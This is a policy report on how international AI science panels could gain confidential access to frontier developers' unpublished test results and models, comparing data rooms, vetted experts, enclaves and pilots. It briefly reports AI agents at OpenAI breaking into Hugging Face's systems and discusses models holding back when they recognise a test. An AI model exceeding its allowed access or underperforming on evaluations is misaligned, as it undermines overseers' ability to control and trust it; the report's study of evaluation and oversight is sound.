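# Confidential access for international AI science panels to developers' data and models

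## What can international AI science panels see today?

International AI science panels are multinational groups of experts who assess for governments what researchers know, and do not yet know, about artificial intelligence. The two main ones are the International AI Safety Report, which the United Kingdom started in 2023, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which began work in 2026. Both summarise evidence that others produce. But much of the most informative evidence is unpublished and held by frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Confidential access would let a panel examine unpublished data, documents or models, with limits on what its members may take away or disclose. No international panel appears to have a full arrangement of this kind.

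### The International AI Safety Report

The report grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. According to the UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the report. His Expert Advisory Panel has members from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and a second in 2026. Shorter updates come out between full reports. The Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025) introduces one from November 2025 on technical safeguards and risk management.

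The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short statement of principles and procedures, sets out the working rules. The chair makes the final decisions on scope, choice of writers and wording. Advisers who still disagree with a near-final draft may have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. The report makes no policy recommendations.

It is based on scientific literature. Because the field moves quickly, the writers may use work that has not been peer reviewed, but they must cite only high-quality sources, acknowledge the limits of the evidence and be transparent about their sources. The only mention of confidentiality is that the process of producing a report should be open, "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues". This exception covers governments' secrets but not companies' secrets.

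So the chair has no power to demand anything from a developer. The text has no rules on whether he may accept unpublished material in confidence, how such material should be stored, or who may read it. The duty to be transparent about sources would also make confidential evidence awkward to use, because the text does not settle whether naming a document that readers cannot see would satisfy that duty. These rules may not be final, since the UK government wrote the organisational part for the first report only and called for a review of the whole text before later reports.

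The report's secretariat is based in the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests advanced AI models. The UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home. The secretariat's staff therefore work in the same organisation as people who test models before release, but the principles and procedures do not entitle the report's writers to see the test results.

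### The UN panel

The UN body has a wider remit and a firmer legal basis. The UN General Assembly established it without a vote on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The panel has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may be a UN employee, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. In March 2026 the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs, so Bengio has a leading role in both bodies.

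Under the resolution, the panel issues "evidence-based scientific assessments synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain. It must give the General Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and may add thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. UN officials do not review or approve its findings. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its next annual report will inform a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027, according to the page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. Since the preliminary report, the panel has published briefs on a security incident at OpenAI, in September, and on countries' capacity to use AI, which UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* listed in November.

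The resolution does not address confidential material. It gives the panel no power to request documents or access from a company or a government, and it places no duty of secrecy on members. The closest provision says the panel "may also consult informally with external experts". A developer's scientist could presumably brief the panel under that clause, though a briefing gives far less access than inspecting the underlying data. The resolution also does not limit "existing research" to published research, so the panel could probably accept unpublished results that a developer offered.

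Any promise to keep such results secret would have to come from the panel's own rules. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed operating principles. In the equivalent bodies for climate and biodiversity, a plenary of all member states decides the rules of procedure. The AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs must draft theirs without such guidance, which leaves them considerable freedom. They could propose a confidentiality procedure, and the General Assembly may also revise the terms of reference at a review due in its 82nd session, which opens in 2027.

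### The vote on the panel's members

The General Assembly's consensus of August 2025 ended on 12 February 2026, when the United States requested a recorded vote on the appointment of the 40 members. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

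The US representative called the panel and the associated dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' press summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She also urged the organisation not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. The panel has no regulatory powers, so the second complaint fits it poorly. The United States was one of two countries that voted no, which matters for access because it has jurisdiction over most of the relevant companies. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, against 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world, by the count used in the panel's preliminary report. The US objection was to the panel as a whole, and confidential access did not come up.

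At the same meeting, the British representative, who supported the panel, urged its members to agree on a procedure for using evidence and to publish it.

### What the panel found about developers' evidence

In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) listed developers' exclusive access to their own systems first among the obstacles to measuring AI. The companies being evaluated also largely design the safety evaluations themselves. Some disclosures are mandatory, but government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". The panel concluded that without independent testing like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". A panel that works from public documents sees even less than those government experts.

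The report also makes the same point in more technical terms. Researchers can train a small program, called a classifier, to read a model's internal activity and estimate whether the model is being honest. For a closed model, outsiders can check such a classifier only if, in the panel's words, "trusted evaluation organizations get deeper access". The panel did not ask for that access for itself, and its concrete next steps do not include confidential access to data or models. Those steps are further thematic briefs, input from the UN dialogue on AI governance, and consultations with scientists. Elsewhere the panel favours a standing platform where developers, governments and scientists can talk.

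Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel warns about companies assessing themselves, yet bases its own claims about AI capabilities heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or groups close to them. They add that the panel does not explain how it corrects for this. The criticism is fair as a point about method. The panel can fix part of the problem by publishing how it weighs evidence by origin, but that would not give it access to results that developers never released.

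The panel's September brief shows how much the panel can do when a developer publishes. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, presents the breach as a case in which a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and a permissive environment came together in a real system. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion mainly to "a highly capable, internal-only research model", which no outsider could have queried. This behaviour became public after it reached another company's computers. An equally worrying result confined to a developer's test environment might leave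 no public evidence for a panel to assess.

### What developers hold back

Companies have several reasons for withholding evidence, and the reasons call for different protections.

Model weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, which determine how it responds. They are the most valuable thing a frontier developer owns, because a thief who copied them could run the model on other computers without the developer's safeguards. A trade secret is information that is commercially valuable because competitors do not have it, such as a developer's method for selecting and filtering its training data. A rival who learned that method could skip years of expensive trial and error.

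Hazardous information could help someone cause serious harm if it became known. An example is the transcript of a safety test in which a model corrects a mistake in a procedure for growing a dangerous pathogen. A leak would mainly harm the public, so publication would be unsafe even if the developer consented. Before reading the transcript, an outside tester might sign a nondisclosure agreement, which is a contract not to reveal what one has seen. The tester would then be liable for repeating the transcript's contents, but the contract would not stop a hacker from taking the tester's copy.

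Outsiders can also have different degrees of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026) proposed three levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the one before. They designed the scale for outside evaluators who test models, and tied it to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access without defining it.

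| Level | What the outsider can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Put questions to it and read its answers and reasoning, including in versions without safety training or filters | Topics included in and excluded from the training data, safeguards in place, brief assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also train it further on chosen data, and see the probability it assigns to each piece of output | Also a detailed account of how the internal tests worked | At least 20 business days |
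| AL3 | Also inspect and alter its internal states | Also full internal test reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

An AL1 tester might, for example, ask a version of the model without safety training how to culture a bacterium. An AL2 tester would train it on biology papers before asking, and an AL3 tester would look inside the model for signs of information that its answers leave out. Outside evaluators have often had less than even AL1 access. Two of them had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Charnock and colleagues judge AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers, but in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried AL3's full view of a closed model's internals. They based their account of current practice on public reports, so private arrangements may have given evaluators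 more access.

### A test case: novices and biological weapons

Suppose a developer has trained a new model but not yet released it, and governments ask a panel whether it would give people without scientific training more help with a biological weapon than they could get from search engines, textbooks and models already on the market. The question is within the UN panel's remit if it concerns criminals or terrorists, because the panel excludes chemical and biological risks only in the military domain.

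Both bodies have examined the general question, but neither has answered it. The 2026 edition of the AI Safety Report found that AI systems can produce laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments, but that substantial uncertainty remains, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on a legal blog. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists the question among its evidence gaps because studies show that AI lowers the expertise such an attack requires, but the extent of the risk remains "poorly understood".

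A panel can see even less of a particular unreleased model, because it has nothing to query and perhaps nothing to read. If the developer published a paragraph reporting that in internal tests the model gave novices no significant help, the panel would first want to know which version the developer tested. A model that refuses dangerous questions looks safe until someone gets round the refusals, and Charnock and colleagues note that results obtained only with safeguards on can make a system appear less dangerous than it is. AL1 would be enough to check this.

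A low score has other possible explanations. The testers may have prompted the model badly, or the model may have held back because it recognised a test. Further training and output probabilities, both available at AL2, help check for the first problem, and examining internal states, possible at AL3, may help check for the second. The paragraph would also omit how many people or tasks the test covered, what resources the comparison group had and how wide the margin of error was. AL2 includes an account of the method, but a biologist has to read the model's instructions to judge whether they would work in a laboratory. The full transcripts, which are also the most hazardous documents in the file, are available only at AL3.

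A panel that reviews evidence but runs no tests of its own might want AL3 access to documents and little or no access to the model. The scale permits this, since a developer need not offer the same level in every respect. But some flaws are very hard to find without looking inside the model, even when the documents are complete. Even with full access, the panel would still have to estimate how far success on the tested steps predicts success in a whole attack, because no responsible experiment lets novices carry an attack through to the end.

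## What arrangements have been proposed?

Company executives, think tanks, academics and governments have proposed ways to bring AI developers and scientists together. Most call for dialogue, common tests or more transparency. A developer can accept a call for dialogue by sending a scientist to a meeting, without sharing any test reports. Only a few proposals deal with evidence that a developer would show to a panel but not to the public. A panel would need such evidence to answer the question about novices and biological weapons.

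### Proposals that deal with unpublished evidence

The idea of giving a panel privileged information predates both of today's panels. On 27 October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley summit, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out principles for a body inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. The seven signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The proposed panel would establish facts about AI capabilities and risks but have no power to regulate or make policy.

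One of the principles is that the panel should protect companies' intellectual property, so that all major actors "feel comfortable sharing information at a high level of detail". This amounts to a call for confidential access, since companies mostly do not publish information that needs such protection. Without regulatory power, the panel would depend on companies choosing to share. The arrangement makes some sense, because a company has less to fear from a body that cannot regulate it and will not pass its methods to competitors.

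The published summary of the proposal states this aim but gives no mechanism for achieving it. It does not specify who would read the material, where the panel would keep it or what would happen if a company refused. Protections for intellectual property would not cover hazardous information, such as the transcript of a pathogen test, which may have little commercial value.

In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) examined more closely why panels lack such information. Their study grew out of a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. They identified a conflict between scientific rigour and timeliness, because a panel that insists on peer-reviewed research for the sake of rigour excludes the most current information. Older scientific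 assessments could rely on journals and on data from member states, but important research in advanced AI often appears outside journals, and companies own and guard much of the newest data.

The International AI Safety Report can cite a company's published test report that has not been peer reviewed, but Pouget and colleagues observed that the Report had no mechanism for taking in proprietary or classified data.

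Pouget and colleagues proposed a trusted intermediary between companies and scientists. A company would give the intermediary its evaluation results, figures on how people use its models and records of observed effects. The intermediary would filter, combine and anonymise the sensitive parts before publication. Pouget and colleagues thought safety institutes "well-placed" for this role, but cautioned that institutes with regulatory powers might have a different relationship with companies. They also mentioned that reporting requirements and safe harbours, which protect a company from penalties for certain disclosures, could encourage accurate reporting. They did not work the idea out in detail.

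An intermediary suits data that remain useful when combined, such as the share of users who ask a model about pathogens. It suits the novice question less well, because an average across companies would hide which model was dangerous. Separate results would be easy to trace to a company even without its name, since only a few companies train frontier models. The panel would also have to trust the intermediary's choices. Pouget and colleagues warned that conflicts of interest, legal worries and competition could influence what companies share, and an intermediary cannot correct for documents it never receives. They offer little evidence that companies would take part beyond one workshop participant's report of meaningful interest from industry.

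The study's comparison of possible hosts for an annual report on advanced AI also bears on access. Pouget and colleagues expected safety institutes to have the closest connections to companies, but rated a network of institutes, in which most countries had no part, weak on global inclusiveness. They rated the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, strong on inclusiveness and independence, but doubted that it could deal with industry from a position of strength.

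*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed access rules. It is a draft treaty, written by staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, to halt work towards AI that is much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the treaty's coalition, and a technical body would enforce limits on the amount of computation used in training. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². A science panel does not grant or refuse permission for training runs, so the draft is useful to it only as an analogy.

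Before a training run that needs approval, a country would have to report all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the computation. Article IV gives the technical body's staff "supervised access to all data", with protections against copying and a log of access. Staff could review the material at the training site or through a secure mechanism approved by the technical body. Inspectors could not take away data or storage devices. If a country did not give enough access, the technical body could refuse to approve the run.

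These rules resemble those of a secure data room, except that the technical body could also demand copies of the model itself, including the final version. Model weights could therefore leave the developer's site, although training data could not. A science panel that reviews evidence and runs no tests would have no reason to adopt the draft's provision on model copies.

Under Articles IX and X, the United States and China would also place auditors inside selected high-risk organisations. Inspectors of suspected sites would need approval from both the country being inspected and the country that requested the inspection. The technical body would have to protect commercial, industrial and state secrets, but Article X also requires it to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. Companies in either country would therefore have to assume that their disclosures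 would reach the other country's government.

In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest that the technical body could adapt the practices of intelligence agencies, including originator control, which requires the consent of whoever supplied information before anyone passes it on. A strict version of that rule would conflict with the automatic transfer to the two governments. An international panel that wanted to promise originator control would need to leave out any such transfer.

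Article XIII would let the technical body test models and give the participating countries a summary of the results. It would also let the head of the body release details to governments or the public if that might be "necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction from advanced AI". This high standard would not obviously cover an ordinary finding about a model's usefulness to novices. Under Article III, the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could presumably block a release.

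Scher and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent. Its staff may not disclose industrial secrets they learn on duty, yet the agency regularly publishes detailed reports. This suggests that an international body can keep secrets and still inform the public. It is weaker evidence that companies would open their files, because the IAEA inspects nuclear sites under agreements with states.

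The draft's appendix describes a milder early stage in which the United States and China would exchange confidential disclosures once a year. These would cover the purpose and capabilities of high-consequence AI systems, the hardware they run on, and the location and capacity of data centres, but not model weights or algorithms. The information would go to governments, with no role for independent scientists. Scher and colleagues present this as one possible path rather than a recommendation. They also concede that the political will for the full agreement does not exist and that its verification measures could leak sensitive information.

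### Calls for dialogue and cooperation

While governments were negotiating the UN panel, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a structure for it in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. A committee of 15 to 20 experts without current ties to industry or government would write the main report. Four working groups would support the committee, and each could include up to three experts with industry ties to give the panel up-to-date information. An advisory council of companies would meet the committee at least three times a year. The UK's safety institute would serve as vice-chair of the working group on capabilities and risks, on behalf of the wider network of institutes.

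The plan gives companies several ways to share what they know but has no rule on confidential access. Morse and colleagues argued that industry professionals "may be more inclined to share this information" if meetings were held regularly. Regular meetings may build trust, but other parts of the plan would discourage developers from sharing secrets. The company council would comment on drafts of the report, so a confidential result in a draft would reach the developer's competitors. A council of 40 governments would also review the report and could change its wording by a two-thirds majority. The UN chose a simpler structure in which governments do not approve the findings, which removes that second problem. A safety institute could still have a formal role.

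In its July 2026 preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI called structured dialogue between frontier developers, governments and scientists "critical". It judged the existing talks "thematic, partial and ad hoc", including those at the AI summits, in standards bodies, in the network of safety institutes and in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. It suggested, as one promising option, a UN platform that would operate continuously and include all countries.

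Universal membership would help the dialogue but would make the platform poorly suited to sharing confidential material. A developer could explain there how it tests models for biological risks, but it could not responsibly circulate a transcript containing corrected laboratory instructions. The platform might be more useful for negotiating the terms on which a much smaller group would read the transcript elsewhere.

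The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw emerging agreement: AI's promise and wider effects, the gaps between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. None of the four concerns developers' unpublished evidence. When the co-chairs refer to "access", they mean countries' access to technology and resources, not scientists' access to companies' files.

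Some participants in the Dialogue wanted more scrutiny of frontier models. According to a co-chair's account in a United Nations transcript, Secretary-General António Guterres gave a speech stressing common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, a September article, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, called for independent tests of new systems before release. They also wanted developers to publish their safety protocols, and the UN to create a formal channel from the scientific panel to the Dialogue. That channel would carry the panel's findings to diplomats but would not bring developers' evidence to the panel.

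*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, also proposes common tests. It recommends that governments negotiate a roadmap with shared scientific capacity. The plan's first annex would be a global framework for evaluating frontier AI, which could make it easier for a panel to compare different developers' results. Governments would still have to decide whether the panel could see unpublished results.

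Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* reports that Finland's transport and communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026 heeded the call. Her ministry described the summit's main message as the need for human-centred, well-governed development and a fairer distribution of benefits. That message does not address confidential access.

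The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that prime minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The checks would require someone to have access to developers' systems or records, but a national safety institute or a private auditor could do them without sharing anything with an international panel.

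### Five designs

The proposals leave most practical questions open, but they and the wider debate point to five designs:

- A secure data room is a controlled place, physical or virtual, where approved people can examine material but not freely copy it.
- Vetted experts are a few named specialists who read the evidence on the panel's behalf.
- Access through a safety institute means that an institute that has already tested a model passes some of what it learned to the panel.
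- A confidential annex is a restricted part of a report, with evidence that the public part relies on but does not show.
- A legal mandate is a law or treaty that obliges a developer to provide evidence.

The table shows how each design would probably work for an international panel. None of the entries describes an existing arrangement, and negotiators could change them, especially those in the last column.

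| Design | Who sees the evidence | Where it stays | What the public gets | Who can veto publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure data room | Panel members or staff with approval to enter | On the developer's premises or servers, or with a neutral host | Findings based on notes that pass a check on the way out | Whoever checks the notes, probably the developer unless the agreement names someone else |
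| Vetted experts | A few specialists acceptable to the panel and the developer | With the developer | The experts' conclusions, with little of the underlying detail | The developer, to the extent that the experts' contracts allow |
| Access through safety institutes | The institute's staff, and the panel if the institute may share the material | With the institute and the developer | A summary or combined results | The institute or its government, and the developer if originator control applies |
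| Confidential annex | The panel and a short list of readers, such as certain government officials | With the panel's secretariat or another custodian | The main report, without the restricted evidence | The panel decides on the main report, but suppliers of evidence may have a veto under their agreements |
| Legal mandate | The people or bodies that the law names | Wherever the law requires, possibly at the developer's site | Whatever the law allows | The authority that the law names, subject to any appeal to a court |

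The last column matters most for a panel's independence. A developer has good reason to check a scientist's notes for trade secrets and dangerous instructions, but it could also use that check to remove findings that are merely embarrassing. An agreement could reduce this risk by listing the permitted reasons for deletion and having a neutral person settle disputes. It could also allow the panel to say publicly that the developer had removed something.

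A panel that relies on a safety institute's findings may face a second veto, from the institute's government. Suppose the UK's institute found that a model gave novices substantial help, and its contract required the developer's consent before it shared the result. The panel would then need permission from both the developer and the British government. It would avoid the work of doing its own examination, but it would lose control over the timing and wording.

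### How the designs combine

The five designs serve different purposes, so a panel could use more than one. A panel can obtain evidence through a legal mandate or a voluntary agreement with a developer, and examine it through data rooms, vetted experts or safety institutes. A confidential annex lets the panel publish some conclusions widely while sharing the supporting evidence with only a few readers. The panel needs to obtain that evidence before an annex is of any use, and a mandate is of little use if the panel may not report what it finds.

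For the novice question, a full combination might start with a law requiring the developer to open its test file to the panel. Two biologists acceptable to both the panel and the developer would read the transcripts in a data room at the developer's office. They would judge whether the model's instructions would work in a laboratory and write a note without the dangerous details. Someone would check the note before it left the room. The panel would put it in an annex for a small group of readers, and the public report would state how much help the model gave novices and how confident the panel was.

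Each step is a safeguard that someone could also use to delay or stop the work. The developer could challenge the law in court or reject one biologist after another, and the person checking the note could delete its most important sentence. Negotiators would therefore need to settle the right to publish before the panel's members get access. Otherwise the members might learn of a serious danger that they could not disclose.

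Combining some arrangements can also undo the protections they provide. For example, if the panel copied the transcripts into its annex, hazardous information would leave the data room and the panel's secretariat would have to guard it. The annex could instead contain the biologists' reasoning and the documents' reference numbers, while the documents stayed in the data room. A later reviewer with access to the room could then check the reasoning against the same documents.

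Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that combines a legal mandate with on-site review and jointly approved inspectors. Auditors' findings would go into reports to the coalition's governing council, "keeping as much sensitive information confidential as possible", so the reports would somewhat resemble a confidential annex.

A much smaller arrangement would need no new law. One developer could agree to let two or three vetted experts read a single test file in a data room, with the permitted reasons for deletion written down in advance. The co-chairs of the UN panel could include this procedure in the rules they are drafting. The developer could still withdraw at any time, and would be most likely to do so when the evidence was bad for it. A legal mandate would reduce that risk, but it would need the support of a government with power over the developer, which for most frontier developers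 means the United States or China.

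## How would a secure data room or enclave work?

Secure data rooms are already routine in other fields. When one company considers buying another, its advisers may study the target's secrets in a "clean room", and the buyer then keeps them out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues suggest the same practice for outside audits of frontier developers.

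### A visit to a data room

Suppose the panel sends two biologists to find out how much an unreleased model helped novices in the developer's internal tests. They would first request particular documents in writing, such as the test protocol, the transcripts and the comparison group's results. They should also request an index of every biological test the developer ran on the model, because they can't ask for a document by name if they don't know it exists.

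The developer would then approve, narrow or refuse the request. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an access agreement define in advance what outsiders may examine and how they may use it, with independent mediation to settle disputes over scope quickly. Without a deadline, a developer could keep the biologists waiting until after the model's release.

Charnock and colleagues list safeguards from other industries that would suit the visit: personnel screening, escorts, document review rooms, and temporary accounts that give access only to the files a person's task requires. A biologist's account might give access to the transcripts but not the training code, and expire at the end of the week. Visitors would leave their phones outside and use the room's computer to read and take notes.

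That computer would keep a log of who opened which file and when. If a transcript leaked, the log would narrow down the source and protect any visitor who had never opened it. But anyone who reads the log can see which passages the biologists kept returning to, and so guess what worries them. A neutral custodian could hold the log and show it to the developer only after a suspected leak.

Before the biologists' notes leave the room, a reviewer might delete the exact laboratory conditions from a transcript but keep the finding that the model had corrected a mistake most novices make. The uncut notes should stay sealed in the room so that an arbitrator can compare the two versions if the biologists object to a deletion.

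The panel would then receive the approved notes. The visitors' accounts would close, but their duty of confidentiality would continue. The developer would need to keep the file unchanged for an agreed period, because a critic of the panel's draft might raise a point that only the original transcripts could settle.

### Who controls the room

The room could be at the developer's office or with a neutral host, such as a university or a safety institute. The panel could also work remotely, by reading documents on a screen or sending queries to the developer's server.

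OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* sets out a procedure for such queries. OpenMined is a nonprofit that makes PySyft, free software for analysing data that someone else holds. The auditor downloads mock data, which has the same structure as the real data but invented contents, and uses it to write a program. If the owner of the real data reviews and approves the program, it runs on the real data and the auditor receives only the answer. According to OpenDP, a project that makes privacy software, outside researchers have used PySyft this way to query about 70 million rows of data connected with LinkedIn's recommendation algorithm.

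| | Room at the developer | Room run by a neutral host | Remote access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could watch the panel's questions | The developer, through its escorts and logs | The host, and the developer if the host shares its logs | The developer, through its server logs and its review of any program |
| Who could withhold files | The developer, before or between visits | The developer before delivery, the host afterwards | The developer, at any time |
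| Main practical weakness | The panel depends on the developer's staff and schedule | The host must guard a second copy | A reader at home could photograph the screen |

Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent the developer from observing or influencing the tests. Otherwise, if the developer noticed that the biologists always asked about the same step in growing a pathogen, it could train its next model to do badly on that step alone, and the model would look safer than it was.

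A neutral host would offer the most privacy, but it would need security close to the developer's own, because a second copy gives thieves and foreign spies a second target. That is a high standard even for specialists. For example, on 1 October 2026 the UK AISI published an update on recent security changes to its own evaluations and "the work that remains".

In all three arrangements, the developer decides which files go into the room, wherever it is located. A neutral host with a fixed copy could at least stop the developer from removing a document between visits.

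### An audit of training data

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory, worked with OpenMined to try remote querying on a question close to the panel's. An outside evaluator wanted to know whether a language model's training data contained information about certain biological agents. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes the audit.

EleutherAI privately held the data, which consisted of parts of two public collections, Falcon-RefinedWeb and OpenOrca, and a non-public set from the UK AISI with many documents about the biological agents. The evaluator searched for three fairly harmless stand-ins for more dangerous organisms: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The search scored each document by how often it used a term, giving more weight to terms that were rare across the whole collection.

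The search covered more than 200,000 documents and flagged roughly 60. EleutherAI inspected the results and released a summary to the evaluator, who never saw the documents. EleutherAI could read the evaluator's program before approving it, so the setup kept the documents secret but not the program.

| Search term | Share of flagged documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents found |
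|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |

So the search missed more than two in five of the relevant influenza documents. This would matter to a panel because, as OpenMined notes, a large model can learn from only a few loosely related documents. If a search missed this many, finding nothing dangerous would be weak evidence that the data was safe. The organisers could also calculate these percentages only because they already knew which documents were relevant. An evaluator would not know this about a developer's real data, so OpenMined advises evaluators to measure their method's accuracy on other data first.

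The audit did not examine a model. A more basic limitation was that the evaluator had to rely on EleutherAI's assurance that the program had run as specified and on the promised data. OpenMined acknowledged that evaluators would want proof of both.

### How an enclave works

Remote querying also suits the panel badly if its questions are secret, because a developer that reviews a program can read the questions in it. The questions might then end up in a later model's training data, and a good set of questions about pathogens may itself be hazardous information. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that in outside tests of AI models, either the evaluator handed over its questions or the developer handed over its model weights. Contracts and promises not to keep logs reduced the risk but relied on trust.

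A secure enclave is meant to remove that choice. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure that would work as follows if the panel had 200 hazardous questions and the developer had an unreleased model:

1. The two sides agree on a program that puts the questions to the model, grades the answers and outputs a single score. They can develop it with a mock model and mock questions.
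2. One side rents a machine with suitable chips and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power over it.
3. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes a hash, a short string of characters that would almost certainly come out different if anyone had altered the software. The chip signs the hashes with a key derived from secret numbers that its manufacturer burned into it. This signed record is the attestation.
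4. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. Each also supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.
5. The panel sends its questions and the developer sends its model through encrypted connections that end inside the enclave. The chip encrypts everything in working memory with a temporary key, so the machine's operator cannot read it.
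6. Once both sides have approved the code, the program runs and releases the score to the agreed recipients. The enclave then shuts down and the chip destroys the temporary key.

Attestation is only useful if both sides know what software the hashes stand for. Ideally, the source code is public and anyone can rebuild it and get the same hashes. But the developer's code for running its model may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues would let the developer black out those passages. A tool would then check that the hidden code used only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out of the enclave. The panel could hide parts of its grading method in the same way.

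Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because the chip's lowest layer of software is closed. They also have to assume that the manufacturer and the machine's operator will not conspire against them. Attackers have found ways into earlier generations of secure chips.

In medicine, a similar arrangement now lets hospitals have AI models tested on patient records in Google's cloud without exposing the records or the models' code, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*.

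### What the pilots tested

In 2024 OpenMined, the UK AISI and Anthropic piloted an enclave. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the pilot, in which neither Anthropic nor the AISI risked real secrets. They used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of Anthropic's unreleased models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions and answers, in place of the AISI's confidential tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud with an Nvidia H100, the first graphics chip to support this kind of protection.

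A researcher wrote the evaluation program using mock versions of the model and questions. Staff on both sides then reviewed and signed all the code without seeing the data, and could check every action recorded in a shared log. Only the researcher who started the evaluation received the result. The pilot did not hide the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), and a frontier developer would probably insist on hiding it.

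Writing and approving the program took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The call time excludes the internal approval that each organisation also needed to take part. A frontier developer's lawyers and security staff would presumably take much longer over a valuable model than over GPT-2.

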